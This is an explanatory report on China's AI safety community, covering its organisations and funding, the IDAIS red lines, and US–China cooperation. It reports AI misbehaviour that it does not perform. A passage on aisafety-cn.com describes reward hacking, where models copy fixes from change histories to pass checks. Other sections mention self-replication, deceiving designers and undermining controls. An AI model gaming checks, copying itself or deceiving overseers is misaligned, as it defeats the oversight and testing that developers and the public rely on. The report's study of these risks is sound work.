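Cheung and Wang report that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to talk about limits on the most advanced models. Webster reasons that Beijing could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't, so it evidently did not find their risks unacceptable. He thinks that might change after a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a laboratory demonstration that AI can help design a new pathogen. Chinese officials may also expect the United States to run into new dangers first, which would give them time to stop a release. By the British institute's measurements, they would have had four to seven months' warning of hacking dangers in mid-2026. China has since introduced new export controls on AI, which AI Safety in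 China described in October as "not the end of open weight".

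## How do independent groups work, and who pays for them?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is the best-established independent AI safety organisation in China. It counts the country's safety papers, has written risk frameworks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and with staff at Z.ai, and rates the risks of released models. The other independent groups are smaller and newer, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from their organisers.

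### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore. He said in an October 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, that the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, got him thinking about how to govern AI. He became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the release of early language models such as GPT-2, and GovAI's *Brian Tse* credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter. He then returned to Beijing, worked on ethics principles at BAAI, and founded Concordia AI at about the same time.

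Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the 2026 survey of the field, was a senior programme manager at Concordia AI in 2024. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that Ng now oversees the international work, which included a visit to OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

Tse calls Concordia AI an "independent social enterprise", which usually means a business with a social purpose. GovAI's page uses an older name for the group, Concordia Consulting, which suggests that it began by selling advice. Its income figures don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from clients and how much from donations, or whether it relies on any one client more than the rest.

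Tse says Concordia AI does three kinds of work. It sits on standards committees and advises government bodies, helps AI companies write and apply safety frameworks, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, compared it to FAR.AI, an American safety research group that also hosts international meetings, Tse agreed that their missions are similar but said Concordia AI differs in helping to make national policy and standards.

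It writes much of its work in English for foreign readers. Besides the yearly survey and the newsletter, it has published a report on AI safety in Singapore and a study of unofficial talks on AI between China and the West. Its risk-monitoring website, in Chinese and English, now compares 47 models and covers manipulation in addition to the original four kinds of risk.

Foreign researchers depend too much on these publications because nobody else keeps a comparable count of the field. In October 2025 Tse said Concordia AI had found around 31 groups in China with several safety papers, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. The July 2026 survey lists 28 key groups. Some groups may have stopped publishing, or Concordia AI may have changed its counting rules again. An independent count would help show which.

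Concordia AI's main public event is a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In 2024 Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the forum and promised support for safety researchers, according to Concordia AI (2024). The programme brought together people who seldom share a stage. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western AI companies, discussed testing with Wei Kai of the official testing body CAICT. Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen gave speeches, and Concordia AI's staff chaired the panels.

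In the discussion, researchers from Berkeley, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University agreed that existing alignment methods could not ensure that models were safe. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, wanted a tenth of AI research and development to go to safety, and the law professor Ji Weidong supported a third. Neither proposal was binding, but it is useful for foreign visitors to hear someone of Zhang's standing make one in front of a city official.

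### Trusted by both sides, up to a point

Concordia AI can offer foreigners introductions and explanations of Chinese policy in English, and it can offer Chinese laboratories and officials contact with foreign specialists and an account of how foreign companies manage risk. Both groups would find this help hard to get elsewhere. Concordia AI also concentrates on dangers such as hacking, weapons and loss of control, which officials in both countries have acknowledged, so its partners can work with it without first agreeing about politics.

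Personal ties also help. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists Concordia AI among the organisations that connect the two countries' researchers, and argues that dense personal networks kept joint research going after policy cooperation broke down. Tse, for example, worked with GovAI, OpenAI and BAAI before most governments took an interest in AI safety.

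The same position invites doubts. An American sceptic could point out that an organisation which advises Chinese government bodies has good reason not to offend them. It also has a case to make. Tse wrote an opinion piece for *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", and his organisation's reports supply much of the evidence that China is doing so. The organisation also scores models from companies whose frameworks it may have helped to write.

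Concordia AI's monitoring site shows Chinese models with weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply flatter Chinese AI. The Cognitive Revolution notes that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI reached the same ranking through his own work on jailbreaks, and that Concordia AI publishes its results on the open internet without apparent difficulty. So Concordia AI is willing to publish results that embarrass Chinese companies, but doing so is much less risky than criticising the government, and the monitoring site can't show whether it would do that.

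Foreign connections could cause concern in China, where security officials are suspicious of foreign influence on AI. Tse has worked with an American AI company and with Western institutes, and early Chinese interest in AI safety overlapped with effective altruism, a mostly Western movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. But Concordia AI has a place in the working group that drafts China's AI safety standards, so officials evidently haven't found these ties disqualifying.

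### Courses, communities and a hub in Beijing

The people behind aisafety-cn.com call it one of the largest AI safety communities in China, but give no membership figure. They run courses, and their students often work at AI laboratories already. For these students, a course is more a way to bring ideas about safety to their current jobs than a way to enter the field.

The organisers described their next project in a November 2026 post, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026). It concerns the practice environments that developers use for reinforcement learning. For example, a model might get a piece of software with a bug and earn a reward if its repair passes an automatic check. If the software's change history contains the correct repair, the model can copy it and earn the same reward, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that repeatedly earns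 rewards this way learns to look for shortcuts, and CMLKevin and Sun fear that this habit leads to more dangerous behaviour later.

Chinese developers buy many such environments from outside suppliers, and the quality is uneven. CMLKevin and Sun say that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their change histories. They want to place a team of auditors alongside the safety staff in each laboratory to find and repair faulty environments, and to publish regular reports on the faults. They compare this to Erowid, a website that gives drug users safety information. The comparison is apt because they assume companies will keep training more powerful models and want to make that training less harmful.

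The plan is practical, and companies have a commercial reason to accept it, because a model that has learned to cheat is a worse product. But it would put the auditors in an awkward position, since they would depend on the laboratories' goodwill for access while publishing reports on what they found wrong there.

The organisers CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, though they qualify this with "afaik" (as far as they know). If the estimate held for all nine leading developers whose safety disclosures SemiAnalysis examined, the total would be 45 to 90 people. CMLKevin and Sun have talked to laboratory employees, who are in a position to know, but they are also proposing to supply the missing staff, so a low number helps their case. The estimate presumably leaves out the much larger job of keeping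 banned content out of chatbots. It may also be inaccurate for some companies, such as ByteDance, which has a new safety department.

The employees' explanation for the small teams is believable. Project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities, and most people in the companies think slowing the development cycle isn't worth it.

Tsinghua University's College of AI launched a better-connected project, an AI safety hub, in July 2026, a couple of days before the World AI Conference. Labenz, who attended the launch, reports on The Cognitive Revolution that speakers repeatedly named as their models Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), two centres where safety researchers from different organisations share a building. The speakers counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide and hoped to make theirs one of the best by sending students abroad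 and bringing foreign researchers to Beijing for residencies. The founding board includes a European professor who is moving to the city.

The research presented cited many Western studies, including work by Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. Western interest in the Chinese research was slight. Labenz searched for English-language coverage of the launch and found none, only Tsinghua's own announcement in Chinese.

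Unlike the independent groups it is modeled on, the hub belongs to a university, which gives it a building, a supply of students and some protection. Because of this, the people who do well there will probably be those who can build an academic career, as most Chinese safety researchers already do. It is too early to say where its residents and students will go next.

### Why there is so little money

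The Beijing hub lacks the kind of large, general-support grant that LISA, a centre in London, has received. In March 2025 a single American funder gave LISA £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million), according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). That is roughly four times what safety research would have received from the two early Chinese grant calls together. Because the grant was for general support, LISA could spend it on rent or salaries without tying it to one project.

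China's Overseas NGO Law restricts how foreign foundations can fund Chinese groups. According to EconoTimes, a foreign non-profit must either register a representative office in China or file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. If it works through a partner, the money must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. A foundation that takes neither route may not carry out activities in China or pay anyone else to do them on its behalf.

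Chinese law doesn't forbid AI safety research, but it gives foreign foundations a strong reason to fund researchers at universities rather than independent groups. If an American foundation wants to pay university researchers in Beijing to study deception in AI models for a year, their university can probably act as the partner, provided it is willing. Researchers with no institution behind them must first find an established one that will take responsibility for foreign money on a sensitive subject.

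Chinese donors face different difficulties. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added a statement to Article 4 that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This doesn't obstruct research on topics such as how to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, but it might make a donor hesitate to fund a group that planned to criticise official AI policy.

Large-scale charity is also fairly recent in China. Nick Corvino, who studies China, AI and biosecurity as a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, traces the growth of the modern charitable sector to the period after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and treats the 2016 Charity Law as a milestone. In his ChinaTalk essay of 5 October 2026, he argues that the rules and the sources of money both favour established institutions, and that few independent researchers can find a full-time post.

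The national figures are consistent with his argument but don't prove it. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and a data company estimated, in a report cited by EconoTimes, that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023.

| Donations in 2023 | Billion yuan | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From companies | 115.6 | 76.58% |
| From individuals | 33.9 | 22.42% |
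| For scientific research, from all donors | 14.6 | 9.65% |

Nobody knows how much of the research money went to AI safety. That money was only a tenth of all giving, but it came to about $2 billion, and one per cent of it would pay for a dozen hubs the size of the London grant. The shortage therefore has as much to do with who gives as with how much they give. Wealthy individuals paid for much of the early Western work, but in China individuals provide less than a quarter of donations, around 24 yuan (a little over $3) per person in 2023. Companies are unlikely to use their charity budgets to fund research that might support slowing the industry down.

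Selling services is one way around all this, which may be part of why Concordia AI is a business. The drawback, Corvino notes, is that a commercial safety provider needs paying customers. Companies may well pay for help with a risk framework or a faulty training environment, but it is harder to think of a customer for a five-year study of whether alignment is possible.

### A pessimist's view from 2023

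In April 2023, Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer in China, looked for an AI safety community there and found almost nothing (*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, 2023). The only significant group Lao Mein found was Anyuan, Concordia AI's Chinese name, and it was only recruiting and training people. Just one group was doing technical alignment work, and its founder paid for everything himself and could not navigate the Western grant system. The online forums consisted mostly of expatriates and people outside China who repeated or translated Western ideas in English. Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build a field for more than five years, and Lao Mein expected no change in the next five.

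That forecast was wrong, and the description was probably too gloomy even at the time. One reader complained that the post offered almost no evidence. Six months later, Concordia AI's first survey found 13 key research groups, and since papers take months to write, some of those groups must already have been working when the post appeared. Lao Mein had looked in forums for a movement like the Western one, but the Chinese field was forming in university laboratories. Concordia AI has since expanded beyond recruitment into testing models and drafting standards.

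Lao Mein gave a more perceptive explanation for why the forums were so empty, blaming a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. Lao Mein also warned that an appeal to altruism would strike most Chinese people as naive. Another commenter, who had left China in 2015, thought this too sweeping and knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good. But the field did develop without the culture that surrounds it in the West. In 2026 Labenz asked a Chinese professor with many safety papers whether colleagues swapped estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no, and added that they did not read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI, because it was "too political".

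Funding has changed least since 2023, and there are still few paid jobs outside the companies and universities. In a reply to readers of the 2023 post, Lao Mein wrote that coworkers usually found AI risk interesting and would consider switching jobs if a company working on the problem paid well, but then went back to what they were doing. Such a person can now take a course with other laboratory employees or visit a hub at Tsinghua, and could perhaps join one of the small safety teams inside a company. The organisers of aisafety-cn.com ended their November 2026 post by asking Western readers for investments or donations.

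## How do Chinese and Western researchers work together?

Chinese and Western specialists in AI safety meet several times a year and have signed a series of joint statements, but they hardly ever test models together.

| Kind of tie | Example | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Regular and high-level, but binding on nobody |
| Joint reports | 2026 Singapore Consensus | Broad, with companies and official testers taking part as individuals |
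| Co-written papers | US–China papers at machine-learning conferences | Common in AI generally; no count for safety |
| Exchanges of people | Concordia AI's American visits | Frequent, but dependent on a few organisations |
| Shared testing | Common software such as Inspect | Weak: similar tools, separate tests |

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from AI companies, according to the series' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The first meeting took place near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit. Its participants called for joint research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks.

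The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, had the best-known result. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- give people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
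- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The other lines depend on the last one, on deception, because tests are worthless if a model can fool its testers. A test can show that a model has crossed the lines on copying, cyberattacks or deception, because these limit what a system is able to do. The line on power-seeking is harder to test because it limits how a system behaves, and someone would also have to define "unduly".

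The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

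The signatories included Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research Li Hang, but nobody from a leading Western AI company. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers.

Red lines turned up in many places after the Beijing meeting, though the meeting wasn't necessarily the reason. Two cases have a documented connection to the Beijing statement. Fudan's researchers took the red line in the title of their first self-replication paper from it, and the World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned it when proposing similar limits on AI behaviour. The other cases only resemble the statement. Zhou Bowen proposed yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference four months after the meeting. In September 2024 TC260 recommended registering AI systems above "a certain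 threshold", much as the scientists in Beijing had. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities for AI governance, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

In Venice in September 2024, the group called AI safety a "global public good" that rivals should work on together despite their other differences. The participants proposed international agreements for AI emergencies and more research on ways to verify what developers and governments say about their AI systems. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also repeats the group's suggestion to make market access depend on global standards. This time the signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

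One session in Venice dealt with early warning thresholds and another with AI safety institutes. Five months later Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, and the English version of its founding statement proposed "early warning thresholds". Yao, Xue and Fu, the best-known figures in CnAISDA, had all signed the Venice statement. These overlaps are probably the clearest sign that the dialogues influenced a Chinese institution.

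The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Earlier statements had treated dangerous behaviour by AI mostly as a future problem, but now the scientists wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They demanded safety tests and monitoring before and after release, global red lines that an international body could help verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

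Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Official summaries of both meetings mention safety, but not which risks the participants discussed. It is not known what the officials took from the conversations.

The latest meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about criminals and terrorists using AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), its main warning was that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published the full text in both languages, and it has more practical proposals than the earlier statements. Governments and developers would agree on levels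 of hacking ability that trigger tests and a delayed release, and would set them in a legal compact rather than voluntary promises. Vetted defenders would get early access so they could repair flaws. Developers of open-weight models would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders.

The focus on "non-state actors" made agreement easier because it let Chinese and American signatories discuss cyberattacks without discussing their own governments' hackers. Four months later, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and let vetted security partners test the model first, which is close to what the London group had recommended. But Anthropic was already limiting its strongest hacking model to vetted organisations, so Z.ai may simply have been following a competitor.

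### Joint reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. China has a place on its advisory panel, and the report also lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. According to Liu and Yuan, more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations took part. Bengio, as chair, is ultimately responsible for the text, so Chinese participation doesn't mean Beijing accepts every finding.

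The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets research priorities. Casper and Mindermann wrote it with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI after a meeting in Singapore in May. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. CAICT and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes also took part, but nobody from the American institute is listed as a contributor.

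They all contributed as individuals, which made it easier for them to agree but also lets their employers ignore the result more easily. They agreed that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with biochemical abilities, and that filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. They also said that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If that is right, better research isn't enough, and companies also need stronger reasons to use it.

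Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 and another edition in 2026. The 2025 report had about 40 contributors from China and abroad. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it noted that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border tests of frontier models, and proposed a wider system centred on the United Nations. The system would include shared testing tools, early warnings, and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments or halting a model's deployment. Countries would also jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

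This report has an unusually direct route to Chinese regulators because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) organises the conference. Ten months later, a CAC official, Wang Lihong, listed loss of control second among AI risks. The report may have influenced this, but official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, so the report's subject was not a priority for the politicians there. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also chair AIR Net, an international network on AI development and governance.

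### How often do they publish together?

Chinese and American researchers write many AI papers together. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 9,660 for 2021, about five times as many as in 2010 and nearly three times the number by American and British co-authors. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, 2025) cites Georgetown University's count of over 46,000 in a decade, more than for any other two countries.

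A more recent count covers only NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Will Knight of WIRED used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to analyse 5,290 papers from the 2025 conference and found 141 collaborations between American and Chinese laboratories, or 2.7 per cent of the papers. In 2024 there were 134 among 4,497 papers, or 3.0 per cent. Codex may have misread some authors' affiliations, and the difference between the two years is too small to be a trend, but joint work had not collapsed.

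None of these counts separates safety from the rest of AI, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Joint safety papers do exist. For example, Chinese researchers wrote SafeProtein with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton. Concordia AI could probably count such papers by checking the affiliations on each paper in its database. That count would need careful interpretation, because it would treat a paper by a Stanford student and a former classmate in Beijing the same as one from a formal project between two laboratories.

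### Visits, and what the Americans wanted to know

Chinese and American companies and experts began meeting privately before most of the public events. American AI companies, including OpenAI, met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, on its first survey of the field. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum visited Yao's college at Tsinghua and met scholars at Fudan to compare rules for frontier AI.

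In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's staff made a longer tour of the United States, where they attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly, and met technology companies in New York and Washington. In October they briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on China's approach to safety. Maxwell, summarising a report by Politico, writes that Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted, while Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

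Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said the American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same, and in how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. Ng and Brian Tse said the talks also covered Chinese research and how countries could coordinate a slowdown.

The account of the questions comes from one side, and Maxwell does not report what Concordia AI asked the Americans in return. The questions are reasonable, but Concordia AI can answer only the second from its own work. It can't commit the Chinese government or any Chinese developer to slowing down, just as a technical employee at OpenAI can't commit the US government.

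Cooperation on testing is less developed than these contacts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the British institute's software, and the British and American institutes test Chinese models, but each publishes its own results. There seems to be no published case of a Western government institute and a Chinese institution testing a frontier model together. Singapore's work with BAAI comes closest. The World AI Conference's 2025 action plan included shared platforms whose results countries would recognise, but Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for building them.

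### What gets in the way

American export law generally exempts published research, so co-writing a paper is fairly safe, but privately explaining controlled technology can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in California. People are more cautious still when a partner is on the Entity List, as BAAI is. Export rules can also change suddenly. In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, according to a senators' letter described in Fortune (2026). An order like that also cuts off outside researchers who were studying the models for safety problems.

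Chinese law creates risks for people who share information. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", which is broad enough to worry someone holding an alarming test result. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid sharing details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker. This directly obstructs the London group's proposal that leading AI countries share such information. In October 2026, Concordia AI was also analysing new Chinese export controls on AI.

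Visas are another difficulty. A 2020 presidential proclamation suspended entry to the United States for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", the armed forces' use of civilian technology. All five IDAIS meetings have been in Europe or China. The organisers haven't given visas as the reason, but a meeting in London is easier for both delegations to attend than one in the United States.

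American companies are also suspicious of Chinese developers because of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect attempts to distill their models, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). The dispute could also affect safety research, because a Shanghai laboratory that sends an American model hundreds of thousands of prompts to learn when it gives deceptive answers may look much like a company copying the model.

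Politics affects this cooperation. AI Safety in China reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" international attempts to control AI centrally. China Focus notes that both the American institute and the international network of institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes how each government sees the other as the problem. Still, the two held official talks on AI in September 2026, even as Donald Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

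### What can rivals safely share?

Xue Lan argued for sharing safety research when the first Singapore Consensus came out in 2025, telling Euronews that even rival governments don't want nuclear accidents in each other's countries. Casper and Mindermann similarly claim that sharing much of what safety researchers learn helps everybody at "little to no competitive cost". They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and much of the dispute is about how large that exception should be.

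*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) describes four risks of joint work. It could speed up dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm, for example by tampering with a shared system. The severity of these risks depends on the subject, and Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable areas. The table applies this reasoning more widely, and its ratings are judgements rather than results from the paper.

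| What the two sides might share | What a rival could gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, incident procedures, emergency contacts | Very little | Low |
| Ways to verify a claim without seeing the model | Some knowledge of how the other side would inspect it | Low to moderate |
| Methods for detecting deception or awareness of tests | Better tests, and hints on how to pass them | Low to moderate |
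| Alignment training methods | More useful products | Moderate |
| Detailed results of hacking or biology tests | Working attacks, or a list of what to pursue | High |
| Unreleased weights or unrestricted access to a model | The model itself | Very high |

The worry that safety knowledge also improves capability is well founded. Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University, cut harmful answers and also made the chatbot much more helpful. Fudan's test of agents' hacking ability uncovered a previously unknown flaw in a popular program, which an attacker could use. A filter for dangerous biology is safer to share as a method than as a list of the documents it removes.

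Opponents of sharing can also argue that a method for making a model obey its developer could make a censorship system or a weapon more reliable. Contacts between laboratories give intelligence services opportunities, and a joint statement can make a company look responsible even if its behaviour doesn't change.

These are good reasons to keep test results and model access under tight control, but much weaker reasons to withhold alignment methods, most of which are already public. Researchers at Tsinghua already cite work by Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. Refusing to talk to them would slow them down only slightly, and Western researchers would lose a chance to learn what Chinese laboratories have found.

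### What the ties have changed

The best evidence that foreign contact has influenced China concerns how seriously AI safety is taken there. The Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA concludes that inviting prominent Chinese scientists to the 2023 summit in Britain, and to sign an international statement on extinction risk, made AI safety legitimate as a possible policy priority, though still less important than growth. It traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, so foreign contact strengthened an existing concern. Without that contact, China might still have created a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but its founders would probably have had a harder time making their case.

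Foreign contact has also changed how Chinese researchers work. They use British testing software, measure models against an international group's red lines, and publish frameworks that a Western specialist can understand without much explanation. Chinese influence on Western work is harder to find. Chinese scientists helped write the joint statements and reports, but no Western company is known to have changed its safety policy because of Chinese research.

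Cooperation has had even less effect on the models themselves. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted tests for the red lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. Nine months later Fudan researchers reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves when told to. No international body existed to decide whether that crossed a red line, and both models stayed available for download. There is no public example of a joint statement, report or visit that led a developer in either country to delay or cancel a model.

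## How seriously does China take loss of control, and would it slow down?

On 14 September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered an American appeal for an AI slowdown by warning against "fearmongering". The same day, the standards committee TC260 released a safety framework that lists loss of control under all three of its classes of risk. A government can believe that people might lose control of AI and still refuse to slow it down, so Chinese officials' statements about the danger are a poor guide to the limits they would accept.

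### Who thinks the danger is real?

Some of China's best-known AI scientists take loss of control seriously. Andrew Yao has talked of people being "eliminated". Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said recently that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require countries to cooperate to keep the whole world safe (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). His remark is notable because Zhipu builds frontier models itself.

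Some people close to the regulator also worry about loss of control. In 2025 TC260 adopted the principle of preventing it, and the CAC later posted an expert commentary on the principle on its website. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the commentary described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival and raised the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

The testing body CAICT accepts that loss of control is a risk but ranks it fairly low. In a 58-page report of November 2025, summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave chatbots that leak data in certain industries medium priority, because the harm is fairly small but likely. It gave AGI that becomes self-aware and escapes control medium-low priority, rating the harm as very severe but unlikely in the near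 term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

That ranking depends on how one treats rare disasters. If CAICT had simply multiplied harm by likelihood, a one-in-10,000 chance of harming a billion people would have counted as much as certain harm to 100,000. Giving immature technology lower priority also tends to delay preparation until the dangerous systems exist. "Unlikely in the near term" was easier to defend in November 2025, before CAICT ran tests in which several frontier models attacked real systems.

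Others treat loss of control as a distraction, or hardly think about it. After visiting the World AI Conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that it was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. Developers there defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". People who expect AGI to be like a very capable office worker have less reason to fear a takeover.

This may already be out of date for some companies. Thorbecke lists several changes in the weeks before December. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included tests of frontier risks by outside evaluators, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of loss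 of control were already appearing. Chinese rules don't require regular tests of this kind, so the companies seem to be doing more than they have to, though they may also want to reassure foreign customers.

### Whose control does Xi mean?

Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". He made the same point in Washington in September, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China's official account of his November meeting with Donald Trump uses almost the same words. Paul Triolo, who wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, calls the July remarks groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked at the conference that they "could have been written by me".

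"Human control" could mean control by the user, the developer or the Communist Party. An AI agent that nobody can shut down would be outside the control of all three. A chatbot that helps its user organise a protest is under the user's control but not the Party's. A surveillance system that reliably carries out government orders might satisfy the Party but alarm the people it watches.

The evidence supports more than one reading. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The state security minister's list of AI risks includes a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). But the warning and emergency systems that Xi wants would also be useful against an AI system that nobody controls.

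Thorbecke argues that the Party's obsession with control is a reason to take its safety efforts seriously, because the Party has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its grip on power. This argument is persuasive for an AI system that nobody can stop, since the Party and foreign safety researchers would both want to stop it. It gives no reassurance about a powerful system that does exactly what the Party wants.

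### The September dispute over slowing down

The dispute began in the United States. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces it to a post on 8 September in which the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk agreed within hours and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026).

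Amodei accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He thought his measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI in an editorial on 13 September. The next day Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Trump saying that weekend that "whoever wins AI, wins", a view no more favorable to a slowdown.

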